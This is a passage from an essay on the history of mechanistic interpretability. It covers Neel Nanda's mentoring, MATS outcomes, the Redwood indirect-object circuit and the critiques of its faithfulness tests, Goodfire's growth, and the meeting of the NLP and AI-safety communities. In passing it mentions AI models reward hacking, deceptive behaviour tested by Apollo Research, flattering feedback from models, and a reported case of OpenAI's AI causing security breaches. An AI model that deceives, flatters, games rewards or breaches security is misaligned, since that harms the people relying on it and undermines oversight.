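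The Clarity team worked more slowly. The months it spent on the curve detectors were worthwhile because the detectors became the field's standard example. The small jobs on Distill's Slack were the closest it came to offering beginners throwaway projects. Nanda's approach is probably better for learning, since someone who tries ten small things in a month makes more mistakes to learn from, but it is less clearly a good way to answer questions that take months of patient work.

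Nanda and the Clarity team agree more about exploration. Nanda thinks it often takes up more than half of an interpretability project, and that people get stuck because they feel they are failing when they have no hypothesis to test. But he also wants them to form several possible explanations early, because it is hard to be surprised when you have no expectations.

His work on the board game Othello is a good example. Other researchers had trained a model to predict moves, and found that a simple classifier couldn't read the colour of each piece from the model's activations. Nanda found that the model instead represented whether each piece belonged to the player whose turn it was. Suppose it stores +1 for the current player's pieces and −1 for the opponent's. A black piece is then +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so no single value means "black" for a simple classifier to detect.

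Nanda also tells beginners to be suspicious of exciting results. False results often look more exciting than true ones, because a bug or a lucky sample can produce almost anything. As a made-up example, suppose that 50 of 100 results are true, and that 10% of the true results and 40% of the false ones look exciting. Then 5 true results and 20 false ones look exciting, so an exciting result has only a 20% chance of being true.

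He therefore recommends thinking of ways a result could be wrong before testing it, showing readers some randomly chosen examples, and checking whether a simpler method does just as well. The Clarity team was good at thinking of ways its results could be wrong, as its work on the curve detectors shows. But it published few randomly chosen examples of circuits, and it left the comparison of feature visualization with ordinary photographs to Borowski and colleagues.

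Like Olah and Carter, Nanda treats writing as part of the research. He uses their word, distillation, for the last stage of a project, and says that people often realize what a project was about, or which experiment they forgot, only when they write it up. Distill articles had diagrams for readers to explore, but Nanda tells his scholars to choose a few claims because readers won't remember more. He also tells them that a good paper can get them a job no matter where they wrote it.

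He also tells beginners to use AI models throughout, for coding, finding earlier work and testing their own understanding, advice that would have made little sense in 2021. Because the models' feedback tends to be flattering, he suggests presenting a draft as the work of a friend who wants brutal criticism. The models give people without a mentor another source of quick, though unreliable, feedback.

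### What can the success stories prove?

The link between Olah and Nanda is unusually well documented, because they wrote papers together and Nanda is specific about how Olah helped him. But the effect of Olah's supervision is hard to separate from that of his articles, which had attracted Nanda to the subject before Olah was his boss. Reading probably influenced many more people than supervision did, but it leaves little evidence beyond citations and remarks like those of Nanda's viewers.

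The use of shared software is easier to verify than someone's memory of good advice. TransformerLens' *Gallery* lists research that used the library, starting with Nanda's paper on grokking. But a person can use TransformerLens without accepting any of Olah's ideas about circuits, so the list is better evidence that the tool was useful than that the ideas spread.

The careers of Nanda's scholars are harder to interpret, because he chose them from a large group of people who already wanted to do this work, and some already knew the field. Conmy and Engels had each written several good interpretability papers before he supervised them, though both say he still helped. Five of the eight scholars in one recent group are more persuasive cases, because they had little experience of interpretability and Nanda thought they did extremely well.

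The figures for MATS as a whole have the same weakness. In early 2026 MATS reported that about 80% of its 446 fellows to date were working directly in AI safety or security, but many of them might have found such jobs anyway.

In 2025 MATS asked its alumni what had helped them, and 123 replied. In its analysis, MATS warns that people who had done well were more likely to answer. Alumni mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. Skill was the most common answer, but credentials and contacts together got 75 mentions. If those matter most, MATS affects who gets to do the research more than how well they do it.

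Nanda could get better evidence of his influence by comparing the candidates who only just got into the 12-week program with those who only just missed it, since both groups had completed the same five weeks. The comparison would probably understate his influence, because he also helped eight to ten of the unsuccessful candidates in one round write papers, but it would still be more informative than a list of people who succeeded. Nanda attributes his own career mostly to luck, since he joined when the field was tiny and a newcomer could become one of its most experienced people within a few years.

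### A mentor's blind spots

A student who asks a mentor to rate research ideas learns to predict the mentor's ratings, which may be wrong. Random errors average out over many ratings, but if the mentor always rates one kind of project two points too low, the student learns to underrate it too, and more ratings reinforce the bias. When a few people train much of a field, many of its researchers can pick up the same blind spots.

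Olah was aware of this. One of his exercises is to ask where your research community has been wrong and to make the best case for a rival school. He also warned that students who adjust their interests to please an adviser produce ideas "optimized for compromise rather than quality".

In a reply that Olah added to *Research Taste Exercises*, Christian Szegedy, the first author of the InceptionV1 paper, said that most of his research errors came from listening to mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began as ideas everyone called useless or uninteresting. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to be giving advice.

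Admissions can narrow a field too. Nanda told applicants in 2025 that he welcomed surprises but would be more excited by problems that matched his interests, and gave them a long list of suggestions. For its technical research track in 2026, MATS multiplied each applicant's research score by 1 if their experience closely matched the projects they had applied for, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area, and by 0.6 if it was distant. A physicist with a score of 90 but no relevant experience would drop to 54, below an interpretability student with a score of 60. A rule like this makes it harder for people with unfamiliar ideas to get in, though relevant experience may well predict success in a short program.

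In 2023 Nanda called superposition probably the biggest frontier in the field and urged people to work on it. Two years later he warned beginners that small improvements to sparse autoencoders, the main tool for studying superposition, had become a fad, and he included some of his own papers in the criticism. He was right to say so, but when a popular teacher changes his mind, he can redirect many people at once.

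These are good reasons to expect some narrowing, but they don't show how much has occurred. MATS has had more than 100 mentors, and its alumni have founded organizations with their own research programs. Nanda himself is also a counterexample, since he learned the field from Olah and then gave up the goal of complete reverse engineering that had drawn him to it. He is glad he didn't do a PhD, but he still recommends one to some people who want to start a new line of research, partly because nobody in a PhD program is likely to stop them.

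## How far did the approach spread, and how much of it was new?

The circuits approach spread through mentoring and as researchers changed employers, and people who had never worked with Olah learned the methods from papers and free software. By 2026 several AI companies, nonprofits and universities had groups doing this kind of work. Some of their methods were older than many newcomers realized, because researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies software for human language, had been looking inside language models since at least 2016.

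### Where the methods went

Redwood Research, the nonprofit that had tested Anthropic's account of induction heads, was one of the first outside groups to describe a large circuit in a language model. Five of its researchers described it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, November 2022). They thanked Nanda for feedback, and their code builds on the library he later renamed TransformerLens.

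One of the five, Arthur Conmy, then moved to Google DeepMind. Deng credits Tom McGrath with founding the mechanistic interpretability team there. Nanda, who had learned the methods at Anthropic, joined in 2023.

OpenAI kept working on interpretability after Olah left. Cammarata started the automated study of neurons that the company published in 2023. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues published a paper on sparse autoencoders, which Saphra and Wiegreffe list among a flurry of papers that followed Anthropic's. Gao's work on sparse transformers was published in 2025.

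Lee Sharkey's group tried sparse autoencoders on language models before Anthropic published its results. Sharkey later worked at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and in 2024 he and three colleagues presented a new way of training the autoencoders.

University groups taught and tested the methods. *Circuit Discovery*, a course page from David Bau's research group, teaches the Redwood circuit. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst later found a flaw in how people had tested that circuit. In 2024, Bau and others organized a New England workshop series on mechanistic interpretability.

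Goodfire raised the most money. It announced $7 million in funding in August 2024 and, according to its blog, $50 million in April 2025. In 2026 it announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that it had raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. McGrath became its chief scientist, and Gorton, who had looked for the missing curve detectors, co-wrote a Goodfire post in January 2025. *Zoom In* had six authors in 2020, while Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* had 18 in 2026.

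Goodfire also announced projects in materials science and genomic medicine in 2025. These projects resemble the "microscope AI" that Olah had hoped people would learn from.

In November 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times its last valuation (*OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*). According to the article, Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. A companion newsletter describes the talks as being about "a possible acquisition or partnership". An acquisition would have brought Cammarata back to OpenAI.

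Seyfferth (2026), in *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire für über 5 Mrd*, summarized the report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire on 16 November. The same day, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire and Apollo Research among four outside organizations that would assess its models and safeguards from within the company. An assessor that hopes to be bought by the company it assesses has a conflict of interest, so OpenAI's rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods matter a lot here. The reported price shows how much a leading developer might pay for this expertise, but it is little evidence of how well the methods work.

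### Completing a sentence about Mary and John

The Redwood circuit shows how outsiders used and changed the approach. Wang and colleagues wanted to explain a whole behaviour, from prompt to answer, in a model that nobody had simplified for the purpose. They gave GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object.

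Across 100,000 prompts of this kind, the model assigned a higher probability to the correct name than to the other name 99.3% of the time. The correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers used a form of activation patching, which swaps activations between prompts. They ran the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". They ran the original again, but replaced one head's output with its output from the second prompt. If the preference for "Mary" shrank, that head had been carrying information about the names.

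A head can affect the answer directly or by changing what later heads do. Suppose the preference for "Mary" is 4 logits. Head A adds 2 directly and 1 through its effect on head B, and the rest of the model adds 1. Replacing A's output everywhere lowers the preference to 1. Wang and colleagues' version, path patching, replaces it along one route at a time. Replacing only what A sends directly to the answer lowers the preference to 2, and replacing only what it sends to B lowers it to 3.

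The researchers started at the answer and worked backward. They first looked for heads that affected the answer directly, then for heads that affected those, and so on. They ended up with 26 heads:

| Type of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attends to "Mary" and copies it |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Makes the name it attends to less likely |
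| Backup name mover | 8 | Helps copy the name if the name movers stop working |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At the final "to", attends to the second "John" and steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token | 9 | Help detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |

Together the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five most likely next tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

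The signal between the heads was less predictable. The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John" partly by passing on the name, but mostly by passing on the position where it first appeared. When the researchers altered the position information coming from the duplicate-token and induction heads, the preference for the right name fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position had very little effect.

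Anthropic had described induction heads as copying whatever followed an earlier occurrence of a word, but here their output signaled that "John" was a repeat. A component's role in one task may therefore be a poor guide to its role in another.

Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called this perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model. Olah and colleagues on the Clarity team had connected features, whereas Wang and colleagues connected whole attention heads and left the MLP layers largely unexplained. Removing all the MLP layers after the first made the model unable to do the task.

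### Is the circuit complete?

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They switched off all three name movers to check that they hadn't missed any, and the preference for "Mary" dropped by only 5% because other heads had taken over. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

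This makes it hard to say when a circuit is complete. To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over prompts with unrelated names. The average preference for the right name was then 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. They called this closeness to the full model faithfulness.

But a circuit can be perfectly faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer, either of which is enough for a preference of 4. A researcher who finds only the first route will measure 4 for both the circuit and the model. The omission shows up only if we remove the first route from both, because the circuit then falls to 0 while the model stays at 4. Wang and colleagues therefore also required

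|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

to be small for every set of heads K in the circuit. They called this completeness.

There are far too many sets to test them all. The difference was small for sets chosen at random and for sets made up of whole types of head. But the researchers reported a failure when they searched for the worst case by adding heads to K one at a time. The difference reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire preference. They also found that a simpler circuit, without the negative and backup heads, matched the full model's score more closely than their own circuit did, so a high faithfulness score is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

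The researchers got better evidence by testing a prediction. If the model discards repeated names, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%. They admitted that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

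Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit on similar prompts and found something odd. These are the average preferences for "Mary", in logits:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once, as in the original | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

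On prompts where the proposed procedure should fail, the circuit did much better than the model it was supposed to explain. The test caused this by switching off everything outside the circuit, which left the heads that detect repeats able to receive information only from the second "John". They couldn't detect that "Mary" was repeated too, so they always steered the model away from "John".

Nainani and colleagues then looked for new circuits for these prompts and found that the circuits used all of the original heads, with only some extra connections. Wang and colleagues seem to have found the right components, but the test made their account of how those components work together look more successful than it was.

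*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) uses this circuit as a case study for a more general criticism, that faithfulness scores depend heavily on how researchers switch off the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues had described the individual connections in their circuit but tested it by switching off whole heads.

The size of a circuit also depends on how much of the behaviour it has to reproduce. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), about 1,000 connections were enough to reproduce 85% of a standard model's behaviour on this task, but 90% took 4,000 and 95% took 16,000. That study selected connections automatically, so its numbers don't apply directly to the Redwood circuit, but they suggest that an explanation covering 87% of a behaviour may leave out most of the connections involved.

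Researchers still use the task despite these problems. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token and there is earlier work to compare against. A thoroughly criticized example can be more useful than a new one, since researchers already know what can go wrong. But the work still covers one narrow task in a small model. In a preliminary look at the next larger GPT-2, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads with the most direct effect on the answer didn't attend to the names.

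### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

People in many of these groups call their work mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the term to Olah, who first used it publicly in the Circuits articles. In 2020 most interpretability research on images relied on saliency maps, which were losing credibility. Olah has since confirmed that he wanted a name to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps.

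The name suggests causal mechanisms, but its meaning loosened as more people adopted it. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses. The strictest covers only research that causally explains how a model's internal activations turn an input into an output. A broader technical use covers any study of a model's internals. The other two uses are cultural. One refers to work by the community that grew up around Olah's research and AI safety, and the other to all interpretability research.

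The same study can therefore be mechanistic or not, depending on who is speaking:

| Study | Causal mechanism | Any internals | By the community | All interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic removes induction heads and measures the effect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic labels a feature from the text that activates it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NLP researchers swap activations between prompts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
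| NLP researchers train a classifier to find grammar in activations | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Some researchers want an even stricter definition that would require explaining the whole path from input to output. Induction heads would not meet it because they are only one part of that path, but the Redwood circuit comes much closer.

The cultural use of "mechanistic" led to some strange classifications. In his 2022 guide to the field, Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited for the technique, which used it to edit facts stored in a model. He wrote that mechanistic work "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. Later, people in the community began using gradients to estimate which parts of a model matter, much as saliency maps use them to find important pixels, and by then the label no longer marked the distinction Olah had coined it for.

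### What the newcomers missed

Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from NLP, accept that Olah's approach was new and important in computer vision. They object that after 2021 the newcomers turned to language models without engaging with the people who already studied those models. They argue that this later work continued, and sometimes repeated, what NLP researchers had been doing.

By 2019 NLP researchers had found attention heads that followed grammatical relationships, tested some of them by removing them, and argued at length about whether attention explains a model's behaviour. Others had linked single neurons to sentiment, syntax and bias, and in some cases changed the neurons to confirm the link.

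Activation patching, which Wang and colleagues refined, also has a history in NLP. Jesse Vig and colleagues, and separately Atticus Geiger and colleagues, applied it to neural networks in 2020. In 2018, Anant Subramanian and colleagues set a precedent for sparse autoencoders by converting word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) into sparse lists that people could interpret more easily. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying mathematics further back, to a 1996 paper by Olshausen and Field.

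The most serious oversight may have concerned probes, the simple classifiers that researchers train to find information in a model's activations. In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers discovered that poorly designed probes could seem to find more information in random representations than in trained ones. They responded with better baselines and simpler probes. In 2025 the University of Bristol group reported a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, after many groups had worked on them for two years. Anyone who knew the earlier episode would have had good reason to compare results against random representations from the start.

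The complaint doesn't apply equally to everyone. Wang and colleagues said that path patching extended Vig's method, and they cited the debate over attention. One of the public criticisms that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, from Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel, was of a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others that offered an alternative to studying circuits, so its failings are hard to blame on Olah's followers. The complaint applies more to popular tutorials, many of which began their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers who relied on them could easily have concluded that there was no earlier work.

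The neglect also had practical causes. The newcomers mostly wrote on forums that NLP researchers didn't read, and some took the silence there as a lack of interest. Nanda has acknowledged that they mostly stayed away from the specialized NLP conferences. One reason was a rule, since dropped, that restricted preprints at those conferences.

### What they added

Induction heads are the best example of something new. Earlier researchers had sorted individual attention heads by what they attended to. The Anthropic team explained how a head in one layer uses the output of a head in an earlier layer, and followed the mechanism as it formed during training. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that this went beyond existing work and say that it excited NLP researchers.

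The subject was already doing well, but the newcomers made it much more popular. NLP researchers had held BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the inner workings of their models, since 2018, and their main conference had given interpretability its own track in 2020. The safety movement brought students and millions of dollars in grants. Many NLP researchers began calling their own work mechanistic, partly to signal that they were part of the same conversation.

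The two groups soon began to meet. In 2023 BlackboxNLP held a panel on mechanistic interpretability and invited people from the newer community. The 2024 workshop on the subject at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, had organizers from both groups, including Nanda, Geiger and Mor Geva, an NLP researcher at Tel Aviv University.

Saphra and Wiegreffe worried in 2024 that funding might disappear if people in AI safety lost interest in the approach. Google DeepMind changed direction in 2025 and Anthropic did in 2026, which shows that the concern was reasonable. But by then Goodfire had raised more than $200 million from investors, so the field no longer depended only on safety grants and the largest AI companies.

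### The two communities in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are now much harder to sort into groups. Geiger, who helped develop activation patching in 2020, writes with researchers at Goodfire. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, co-wrote both the Redwood paper and the 2025 study that found a limit to what induction heads explain.

The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has 27 authors, including Saphra, Geva and Hassan Sajjad, who studied neurons in language models before most of the newcomers arrived. One author lists Anthropic as an affiliation. Barez and colleagues write that previously scattered communities have increasingly converged under the name mechanistic interpretability. They start the field's history decades before Olah's articles, and include Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 studies of how networks represent concepts as well as the probes of the 2010s. They present the Circuits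 articles as a foundation of the modern field. The survey gives earlier researchers much of the credit that Saphra and Wiegreffe thought they had been denied, but some of those researchers helped write it, so it can't show how many newcomers now read the older papers.

The survey also describes the field's standards as unsettled and cites recent calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims. The Redwood circuit shows why this is difficult. The Redwood team published its code and an unusually demanding test, but two years passed before anyone noticed that the test favored the circuit.

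In the arguments of late 2026, researchers no longer split along the old division. The people who doubted Cammarata's essay on neurons included Chris Potts, an NLP researcher who had worked with Geiger on causal methods, and Hilton and Nanda from the AI safety side.
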